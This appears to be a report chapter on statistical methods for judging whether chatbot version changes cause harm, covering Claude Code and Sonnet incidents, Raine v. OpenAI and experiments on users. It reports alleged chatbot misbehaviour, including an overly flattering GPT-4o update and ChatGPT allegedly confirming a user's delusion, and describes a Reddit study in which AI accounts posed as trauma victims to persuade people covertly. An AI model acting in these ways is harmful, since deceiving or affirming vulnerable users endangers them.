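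*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed mainly because later users differed from earlier ones. The study followed about 12,000 users from April to September 2024 and compared them with a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day. Across all conversations, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks in six months, and requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users barely changed their habits, and the shifts in the whole population were about three times as large as the shifts within individuals. Differences between light and heavy users were larger still, about ten times the change within individuals.

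ChatGPT's users seem to change more than Copilot's. In OpenAI's data on accounts created since October 2025, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. If the chance of harm per message stayed the same, harm per user would also rise by 50%, even in a fixed group of people on an unchanged model. OpenAI also says that these users had tried twice as many kinds of task, but this is a running total, which can't fall. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants brought more sensitive subjects to the chatbot over time, including mental health. Copilot in 2024 was closely tied to a search engine, which may explain why its users' habits changed less.

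The version may also change what people ask. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) gives an example in which 100 users of each model start by asking for a routine email. Both models succeed 90% of the time, but the new model's successful drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to try something harder, such as a sensitive message to their team. In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the new model gets 10 routine requests and 80 difficult ones. The new model is as good on routine requests (90%) and much better on difficult ones (70% against 30%), yet its second-round success rate is 72%, compared with 83% for the old model.

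Li separates a model's effect on a fixed mix of tasks from the effect of the change in the mix. Let $\pi(s)$ be the share of task type $s$ among requests to a version and $r(s)$ its success or harm rate on that type. Then the change in the overall rate is

$$\sum_s \pi_{\text{old}}(s)\,[r_{\text{new}}(s) - r_{\text{old}}(s)] \;+\; \sum_s [\pi_{\text{new}}(s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(s)]\, r_{\text{new}}(s)$$

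In the second round of the email example, the first sum is a gain of 4 percentage points and the second is a loss of 16, for a net loss of 11 because of rounding. Replay estimates the first sum. An A/B test measures the total, and because both groups see the same advertising and news, any difference in mix between them comes from the version. In a before-and-after comparison, the second sum also includes the effect of users brought in by the advertising.

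### Drift while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues measured how much rates of misbehavior change when OpenAI doesn't release a new model. They plotted weekly rates of their tracked behaviors during the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and compared the changes within each deployment with the changes from one model to the next. They left out GPT-5.4 because their data covered too little of its deployment. For the median behavior, the rate changed more within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger.

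The researchers warn that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in service. A version includes its system prompt, so some of this drift may come from new versions released under an old name. Chance probably explains some of it too. The team used about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's 14 weeks in service, or roughly 14,000 a week if evenly spread. At that volume, a behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear once or twice a week, so its weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero.

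Rates can change from month to month with no release, so a modest change after a launch is weak evidence against the new version. If a rate often rose by half from one month to the next with no release, the same rise after a launch would be unremarkable, but a fivefold rise would need an explanation. To estimate how unusual a change is, the developer can use placebo launches. They pick many past dates with no release, measure the change around each, and count how often it was at least as large as the change around the real launch.

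A replay of the same period can help show how much of a change came from the model. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, hateful replies in real use rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000, a factor of 3.3, but they rose by a factor of only 1.7 in the corresponding replays. The new model probably caused part of the rise, and the rest could have come from different conversations or the faults in OpenAI's replay environment.

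### Interrupted time series

The simplest repair is to allow for a trend. In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits the rate $Y_t$ in week $t$ as

$$Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + e_t$$

where $D_t$ is 0 before the launch and 1 after it, $b$ is the weekly trend, $e_t$ is the unexplained variation and $c$ is the jump at the launch. Suppose harmful replies rose steadily from 10.0 to 11.8 per 100,000 over the ten weeks before the launch, an average of 10.9, and averaged 13.4 over the ten weeks after it. A plain comparison blames the new version for an increase of 2.5. But if the old trend had continued, the later weeks would have averaged 12.9, so the estimated effect of the launch is only 0.5.

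A before-and-after comparison assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the new version and that nothing else happened at the launch to shift the rate. Launches routinely break the second assumption. Tribbia makes the same objection to regression discontinuity in time, a closely related method that compares the periods just before and just after the switch, because marketing and public attention jump when the model changes.

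A campaign or news story around a launch affects all users together, so even with a billion users, one launch is only one observation for separating the effect of publicity from that of the new model. Placebo dates in ordinary weeks don't help because those weeks have no launch campaign. A better check would use past announcements that had similar publicity but left the model unchanged, such as an app redesign, if the developer has made enough of them.

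### Difference-in-differences and synthetic control

Difference-in-differences, described earlier for releases in waves, removes influences shared by all users by subtracting the change among users who don't yet have the new version. A global launch leaves no such users. The developer may have a substitute group, such as business customers who upgrade a month later, but their trend is a poor guide to what would have happened to everyone else without the new version. For example, a television advertisement might lead consumers, but not business customers, to start using a chatbot for companionship.

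Analysts often check the parallel-trends assumption by testing whether the groups' trends differed before the launch, but the test can pass when the estimate is badly wrong. In freeCodeCamp's tutorial, the trends differed by −0.095 percentage points a week (p = 0.44), and the tutorial concludes that the estimate is trustworthy. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.12 points a week, so the true difference could have been anywhere from about −0.34 to +0.15. The periods before and after the launch are centered 15 weeks apart, so differences of that size would bias the estimate by between −5 and +2 points, when the effect being estimated was 5 points. The tutorial's data were simulated with parallel trends, but the test was too imprecise to show that.

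Synthetic control builds a comparison from several untreated groups. The analyst weights them so that their average tracks the treated group before the launch, then uses the same weighted average afterwards to estimate what would have happened without the launch. For example, if one country's harm rate had closely followed 60% of Canada's rate plus 40% of Australia's for a year before the launch, and neither Canada nor Australia got the new version, that combination could serve as an estimate of the country's harm rate had it kept the old version.

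A comparison with untreated groups that matched the treated users before the launch assumes that the match would have continued without it and that the launch didn't affect the untreated groups. When every country gets the new version on the same day, there are no untreated groups. If regulators delay it in a few places, people there still read the same news stories about it and may report more problems with the old model. Users of a competitor's chatbot are not a suitable comparison group either, because the developer can't see that chatbot's logs and the launch may draw users away from it.

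### Reweighting to a fixed population

If the main problem is a change in the mix of users, the developer can compute the harm rate in each group and average the rates, weighted by the old mix. In the invented example, 90% of the old users were lower-risk and 10% were higher-risk. Applying those weights to the post-launch rates gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 per million, the same as before the launch, so the apparent rise came from the change in mix.

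Reweighting works if newcomers carry the same risk as the existing members of their group. Suppose the 10 million new higher-risk users were in worse health and came to harm at a rate of 30 per million on either version. The higher-risk group's rate after the launch would be 25 per million, and the reweighted overall rate would be 4.3 per million, a 13% rise that the new version did not cause. The developer also has to know who belongs to each group. OpenAI's age figures cover only people who gave their age, and few developers know which users have had a psychotic episode.

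Following only people who joined before the launch keeps newcomers out of the comparison, but those people may use the chatbot more over time, and some of them will leave. Reweighting by type of task removes every change in the mix of tasks, including the part that the new version caused. In Li's example, reweighting would put the new model 4 points ahead, even though users actually succeeded 11 points less often. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to know what will happen to users needs the second.

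More elaborate adjustments don't guarantee a better answer. Sigerson and colleagues note that some of the observational methods that gave wrong answers in the Pandora advertising experiment used detailed controls and repeated data on the same people.

### Comparing users on the same version

Tribbia's estimator compares people who use the same version for different things, rather than comparing the weeks before and after a launch. A release may improve coding more than creative writing, so a programmer and a novelist on the same version get different quality. If quality affects how much people use the product, their usage should differ.

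The developer first gets human ratings of each version on each type of task. It then records what share of each user's activity went to each type during an early period, and freezes those shares. The quality that user $i$ experiences in week $t$ is

$$Q_{it} = \sum_c w_{ic}\, q_{c,v(t)}$$

where $w_{ic}$ is the user's frozen share of task $c$ and $q_{c,v(t)}$ is the rating for that task of the version in use that week. The analyst subtracts the average of $Q$ across all users of that version and fits a model that relates what is left to a measure of engagement, such as whether the user was active. The model has a separate term for each version, which absorbs anything that affected all its users equally, including the launch campaign. It also adjusts for time trends, subscription type and earlier activity.

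Freezing the shares at their pre-release values prevents reverse causation. If a release improves coding and people respond by coding more, their current shares are partly a result of the release. However, old shares are an imprecise measure of what people do now, which pulls the estimate toward zero.

Tribbia tested the method on synthetic data with an effect of known size on activity. The data covered 100,000 users over 26 weeks, with versions arriving in weeks 1, 8 and 16. The main model used a subsample of 2,000 users.

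| Method | Share of the true effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Frozen shares and version terms (Tribbia's estimator) | 81% to 88% |
| Difference-in-differences on the same users | 78% |
| Comparing each user only with their own past | 69% |
| Leaving out the version terms | 63% |
| Using current task shares | 62% |

The advantage is large over the two naive versions in the bottom rows but small over difference-in-differences. The estimator also found no effect on the number of prompts, to which Tribbia hadn't added one, and none when the quality figures were shuffled among users. Freezing the shares after three weeks instead of seven lowered the recovery from 87% to 79%.

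Dividing the estimated effect on activity by 0.861, the average correlation between users' early and later task shares, brought it to 102% of the true effect. The same correction made two other estimates worse. It moved the estimate for session length from 99% to 115% of the true effect, and the estimate for the risk of a user leaving from 136% to 158%. Tribbia explains these differences by the form of each model, but found them by comparing the estimates with known true effects, which a company with real data wouldn't have.

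The synthetic data also satisfy the method's central assumption that, after the adjustments, people's earlier mix of tasks is unrelated to how their use would have changed without the release. The recovery figures show how well the estimator works when this assumption holds. Tribbia reports no test on real users, for whom it may not hold. If employers start requiring programmers to use AI in the same month as a release, programmers' activity will rise faster than novelists' regardless of the new model's quality. A launch campaign aimed at programmers would have the same effect, and the version terms wouldn't remove it.

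The estimator may also depend less on the release than it seems to. In the synthetic data, the rating for coding rose from 3.50 to 4.41 and the rating for creative writing from 2.79 to 3.77. Quality therefore rises from 3.36 to 4.28 for a user who spends 80% of the time on coding and 20% on writing, and from 2.93 to 3.90 for a user who does the reverse. Both gain almost the same amount, so the estimator mostly uses the gap between them, which was 0.43 before the release and 0.38 after it. If people who code are more active than people who write for reasons that the adjustments miss, the estimate will include that difference as an effect of quality.

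One of Tribbia's checks could have exposed this problem. It replaced each version's ratings with those of the next version. The next version can't have affected users yet, so a sound method should find no effect, but the check found a strong one. Tribbia attributes this to the synthetic data, in which every task improves with each version and current and future ratings have a correlation of 0.97. That explanation is fair, but the method hasn't yet passed the check. The check would be more informative with real releases that improved some tasks and worsened others.

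The method also can't directly detect an effect that is the same for everyone. If an update made a chatbot more flattering by the same amount in every kind of conversation, the version term would include both the effect of that change and the effects of the publicity. The developer could estimate the overall effect by multiplying the estimated effect of one rating point by the average gain in ratings, but that assumes that a point has the same effect at every level of quality and that the ratings capture what changed.

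A safety team could adapt this method by replacing the quality ratings with each version's rate of harmful replies on each type of task, measured in replay. If the new version doubled the rate in conversations about relationships but left it unchanged in coding, reports of harm should rise mainly among people who already talked to the chatbot about relationships. A rise among programmers too would suggest publicity or a change in reporting. This would take far more users than Tribbia's 2,000, because serious harms are rare.

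## Tracing incidents to a specific version

The comparisons described so far start with a change and measure its effects. After an incident, a developer starts with many complaints or one terrible outcome and looks for the change that caused it. There may be several such changes, or none.

### From complaints to a suspect

The developer first needs a log of which version wrote each reply. The log has to record every part of the version, not only the model's name, as well as the type of server and any experiments the user was in. The developer can then check whether complaints come mostly from one configuration.

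Without such a log, engineers tend to rely on timing, which is weak evidence at a company that changes its product often. If a company makes 40 changes a month on random days, there is a 94% chance that at least one came in the two days before any given spike in complaints. Complaints can also rise when nothing has changed. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had gotten worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted by Willison, that every server was still running the same model file and software as at launch.

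Engineers next have to reproduce the fault with the configuration the user had, including the earlier turns of the conversation. A model's replies vary, so the fault may not appear on the first try. If it affects 2% of replies, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 50 attempts, and by the rule of three, engineers need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Once engineers can reproduce the fault, they can remove changes one at a time and see whether it goes away, which AI researchers call an ablation. This is a real experiment because everything else stays the same, but it can mislead when more than one change is involved. If two changes each cause the fault on their own, removing either one leaves the fault in place, so neither appears to be a cause. If they cause it only together, removing either one fixes it, so each appears to be the sole cause. Engineers can tell these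 cases apart by also adding each change alone to the old version.

Halving the list of possible causes is quicker when there are many changes. With 16 changes in a known order, engineers can test the version that had only the first eight, then keep halving the remaining changes, and find the one that caused the incident in four tests. This works only if a single change was responsible.

### What a rollback shows

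A rollback works like an ablation on live users because it removes the version in question. If complaints rose when the version launched and fall when it is rolled back, any other explanation requires two coincidences instead of one. But a rollback is still a before-and-after comparison, with the same weaknesses as the comparisons made at a launch.

Tracing an incident to a specific version is harder when a developer changes several things at once in an emergency. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began rolling back the April 2025 update, so a fall in complaints about flattery that week couldn't show which step had worked.

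Complaints might also have fallen without the rollback, because developers roll back when complaints are unusually high. Suppose weekly complaints are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the developer rolls back after any week with more than 140. Those weeks average about 147 complaints. If each week is independent of the last, the following weeks will average 100, a fall of almost a third, even if the rollback did nothing. Complaints can also fall because news coverage dies down or the angriest users cancel.

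A rollback can remove a real fault without reducing complaints. A second fault may still be active, or users may be continuing conversations that the bad version already damaged.

A developer that can wait a day or two can get much better evidence by first returning a random half of users to the old version and comparing complaints between the halves. For a minor fault in a system prompt, it could go further and use the prompt on four randomly chosen days out of eight. There are 70 ways to choose those days, so if the prompt had no effect, the four worst days would be exactly the four with the prompt only 1 time in 70. Neither approach suits a dangerous fault, because both leave people exposed to it for longer.

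### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into reports that Claude Code, its coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the reports to three separate changes, none of which altered the model's weights. Anthropic says its API was not affected.

| Change | In effect | Who it affected | What users noticed |
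|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (medium instead of high) | March 4 to April 7 | People on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 who kept the default | The tool seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions on the same two models after an idle hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| A system prompt instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | People on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

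In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change after customers said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting.

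The second change was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour, which would make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again at every later turn. The model kept working but gradually lost the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast, because requests could no longer reuse text the servers had already processed.

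Because each change reached a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, together they looked like one vague decline. In late March, someone who left a session open over lunch could return to a very forgetful assistant, while a colleague who had raised the effort setting and never took a break noticed nothing. Anthropic wrote that it had trouble at first distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

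The overlap would also have confused anyone who judged the fixes by total complaints. When Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, the deletion bug was still active, so complaints might have barely fallen. From April 10 to April 16, none of the three faults was active. The third fault, the prompt, then arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so someone who disliked Claude Code that week could easily have blamed the new model for problems the prompt caused.

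The different slices could have helped, though. A developer with a good log could compare sessions that had been idle for an hour with those that hadn't, before and after March 26. A decline only in the idle sessions would point to something that happens when a session resumes. This is difference-in-differences again, with the same assumption about trends, but far more informative than a total.

Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, tested how servers queue messages. The other changed how the program displays the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

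Assigning users to each experiment independently stops one experiment from confounding another, because each group has the same mix of other experiments, but one change can still switch off another's effect. If a display change hides a bug from 90% of testers, the bug appears a tenth as often in the test as it would among users without that change. Engineers trying to reproduce a complaint therefore have to copy the user's experiment settings, or switch every experiment off and add them back one by one.

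The bug had also gone unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by staff. Many tests start each task in a fresh session, which can't trigger a fault that appears only after an hour idle. Anthropic later ran its code-review tool on the faulty changes again. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had enough of the surrounding code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. One bug is too few to tell how many others the newer model would catch.

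The April 16 instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in its final reply. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction.

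Anthropic gave no margin of error for that figure, and a drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance. The same drop in two models makes this less likely. The earlier tests missed the drop, which is hard to detect at this size. If 3% means that the share of solved tasks fell from 70% to 67%, a test with separate tasks for each prompt would need about 3,800 tasks per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Giving both prompts the same tasks would reduce that number. The result applies only to the prompt as it then stood, since Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

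Anthropic promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continue running ablations. It also promised to improve its code-review tool and make prompt changes easier to audit. Any change that might trade intelligence for something else will get a soak period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. The gradual rollout would help most if Anthropic picked the early users at random, because the deletion bug would then have appeared as a difference between two groups in the same week.

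### Did the three changes explain the complaints?

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the issues "had specific technical causes" and that it had documented them in full. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that the model had shifted from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less deeply. Both symptoms fit Anthropic's account, but the audit compares sessions over time, so it can't show that any one change caused the shift.

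Other users doubted that the list was complete. Some said that Claude Code was passing work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, which Anthropic's account didn't cover. Another user said the length limits were still in the prompt after the announced reversal, and wrote a script to counteract five of the model's bad habits. InfoQ treats the script's success as confirmation that the length limits had done harm, but the script targeted all five habits at once, and any of them could explain the improvement.

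### The September 2025 faults

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. Its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes complaints in August and early September of that year to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run its models.

The largest bug was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for an upcoming feature that handles much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 to how the company spreads traffic across servers made this far worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a string of bad replies while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

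The second fault began on August 25, when a misconfiguration made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third, also in late August, came from a bug in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for its chips. The bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options.

Sonnet 4 had the same name and weights before and after the faults, so comparing model names would have found nothing. Comparing servers would have been far more useful. Suppose 5% of replies from the right servers were poor and 20% from the wrong ones. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall rate of poor replies from 5% to 5.12%, and detecting that rise would take about 520,000 graded replies from before the misrouting and as many from after. Comparing the two sets of servers directly would take about 75 replies from each. This comparison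 would be nearly as good as a randomized one if the misrouting were unrelated to what people asked.

Comparing complaints across platforms is a further check on whether misrouting was the main problem. If it was, complaints should have hardly changed on Google's cloud service, where less than 0.0004% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

The compiler fault shows how hard it can be to attribute an incident to a single change. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this one. In late August 2025, engineers thought they had fixed the root cause and removed the workaround while rewriting some code. An investigator using a change log would correctly trace the incident to the rewrite, but the rewrite did harm only because the compiler fault already existed. The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether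 debugging tools were on.

Anthropic rolled back the rewrite for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the fault on that model. The rollback was sensible, but it gives almost no evidence that the compiler had affected Sonnet 4, because Anthropic fixed the routing error and the stray characters in the same few days, and either repair could explain any improvement. The investigation also widened. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two resolved issues on September 9 and added on September 12 that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

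In the postmortem, Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't reported. It had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, so when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to the traffic change. Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on the live service. Yet six months later its evaluations missed the Claude Code problems, which involved changes to the product around the model and, in one case, sessions that had sat idle.

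### The probability that a version caused one case

In both investigations, engineers could draw on many complaints and inspect the replies that users complained about. It is much harder to tell whether a version caused a single harm, such as a death after long use of a chatbot, because even a perfect randomized experiment gives only rates for groups.

Those rates do bear on the case. The relative risk, $RR$, is the rate of harm on the new version divided by the rate on the old one. The excess fraction is the share of cases on the new version beyond what the old version's rate would have produced:

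$$\text{excess fraction} = \frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

If a million users on the old version have 10 cases and a million on the new one have 15, the relative risk is 1.5 and the excess fraction is 0.5/1.5, or one third (5 of the 15 cases).

*Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that the harm would not have happened without the exposure, given that both occurred. With no confounding, the excess fraction is a lower bound on this probability, so each of the 15 people had at least a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the new version. The chance is exactly one in three if the new version never prevents the harm.

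Suppose an experiment finds 10 cases of a rare harm on the old version and 15 on the new one, in groups of equal size. If the new version prevented none of the 10 cases, it caused five of the 15, or a third. If it prevented four, only six of the 15 would have happened anyway, so it caused the other nine, or 60%. If it prevented all 10, it caused all 15. The counts would be the same in all three situations, so the experiment shows only that the average probability that the new version caused a given case is between a third and 1.

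A chatbot version could plausibly cause a harm in some users and prevent the same harm in others. For example, it may talk some people out of seeking treatment but persuade others to call a crisis line. The excess fraction will then understate the share of cases that the version caused.

Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's action more likely than not caused the injury. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, the level above which the excess fraction is more than half. This rule is conservative if there is no confounding, because the probability of causation can be well above half even at a relative risk of 1.5. But if distressed people are drawn to one particular chatbot, for example, even a relative risk of 3 may not show that the chatbot caused harm.

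The statisticians Freedman and Stark object that group figures may not apply to a particular plaintiff, who may differ from the group. Tian and Pearl reply that if a court insisted on matching every detail of the plaintiff, the probability would become either zero or one and nobody could estimate it, so courts should use the most specific group with reliable data. For a chatbot, that might be people of a similar age with a similar history of depression. Such a group is small, which makes the estimate imprecise. With 30 cases on the new version and 20 on the old in equal groups, the relative risk is 1.5, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 2.6, so the excess fraction could be anywhere from zero to 62%.

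The fraction also leaves out cases that a version only made happen sooner. If someone would have died in November on the old version but died in March on the new one, a study of deaths over the whole year counts one death either way.

Replaying the conversation can add evidence about the particular case. Engineers could give both versions the person's conversation up to the harmful reply, 100 times each. If the new version writes a similar reply 60 times and the old one 5 times, the change of version very probably caused the harmful reply. Replay cannot show whether that reply affected what the person then did.

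### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long use of ChatGPT. On August 26, his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, makes seven claims, including that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race. The suit alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit also says OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations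 about self-harm.

These arguments imply different comparisons. The claim about a rushed version compares GPT-4o, the model at issue, with an earlier or more thoroughly tested one, while the claim about blocking compares it with the same model plus a safeguard. An A/B test of GPT-4o against its predecessor would be relevant only to the first claim, and it might show no difference if both versions let such conversations continue.

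In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, as ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death* reports. It also said he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm before he used ChatGPT, according to a law firm's summary, *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*. Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and told Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was even blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

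The argument about risk factors bears most directly on causation, since it suggests that Adam might have died anyway. But people already at risk may also be the ones a bad version harms most. If similar teenagers had a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 on another version and 3 in 1,000 on GPT-4o (invented figures), the excess fraction would be two thirds. The 100 referrals don't rule out causation either. They suggest that the chatbot may have prevented some deaths, and if it did, the excess fraction would underestimate the share of deaths it caused.

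To examine the version argument closely, a court would also need to know which versions of GPT-4o Adam used and when, because OpenAI updated the model repeatedly under that name. For example, the update that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering launched on April 24, 2025, after Adam's death on April 11, so it can't have contributed to his death.

No trial had begun by August 2026. In February, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The coordinated cases, including the Raines', concern GPT-4o, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the family. On August 4, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan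 Schulman had approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers.

Even a verdict about GPT-4o in one case may not apply to another. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to let the California cases delay a suit by Soelberg's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge as reasoning that whether the model caused Adams' death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's, although both deaths followed the same man's conversations with the same chatbot.

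## Ethical limits on experimenting with users and with risky models

A randomized experiment gives a developer the best evidence that a new version harms people, but only because some people get the version that turns out to be worse. They usually don't know they are in an experiment.

Popular chatbots have so many users that some people in a rollout or test will be in serious trouble. At OpenAI's estimated rates, a canary of 12 million people would include about 18,000 who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and about 8,400 who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some would be minors, since ChatGPT accepts users from the age of 13.

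Agreeing to product testing in the terms of service is weak consent to an experiment. Few people read the terms, which don't describe any particular experiment, and a user can't refuse one experiment without giving up the product. Medical research sets a higher standard. The Belmont Report (1979), which underlies US research rules, says researchers should let people decide for themselves whether to take part and should protect those who are less able to decide. Someone having a psychotic episode couldn't give meaningful consent even if the chatbot asked for it.

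### The Facebook emotional-contagion study

In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds for a week to find out whether emotions spread between users. Kramer, a Facebook data scientist, and two academics, Guillory and Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For one group of users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the feed loaded. Another group had negative posts hidden in the same way. Each group had its own control group, with the same share of posts hidden regardless of emotion. The researchers needed two control groups because positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones, so hiding them removed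 more of the feed.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers argued that even tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale, where they could amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But the study measured words, and people may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different. The average effect could also be tiny even if the few users who were already depressed were affected much more.

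According to the paper, users had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. Anyone who viewed Facebook in English was eligible, so the design did not exclude teenagers or people in crisis. Cornell University's review board had decided that the project fell outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After an outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Kramer apologized and wrote that the benefits of the research "may not have justified all of this anxiety". Later that year, Facebook announced closer internal review for studies of sensitive subjects.

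### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran more than 30 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds, and the researchers used deltas to measure persuasion. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's extended abstract, justifies the study by citing the danger that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

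Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. The experiment had three conditions. One used generic arguments, and another used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In the third, software guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts and tailored the argument to those traits. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, used a model to pick the best and posted it after a delay. In about 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

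In the team's preliminary writeup, AI comments won deltas about 9% to 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The comparison with humans was not randomized, since people choose which posts to answer. Tailored arguments won deltas about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, so profiling people without their knowledge, the most invasive part of the experiment, added almost no persuasion.

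The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. The team apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said that the subject was important enough to justify it, that they had checked every comment by hand for harm, and that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". The university at first called the risks minimal and would not block publication, though it formally warned the principal investigator. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and the researchers then decided not to publish. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice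 wasn't legally binding. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee planned stricter reviews and more coordination with communities.

The scandal also led to the loss of evidence. Jaidka and Ahmed note that the released archive doesn't show which comment came from which condition, so outsiders can't check whether tailoring had any effect.

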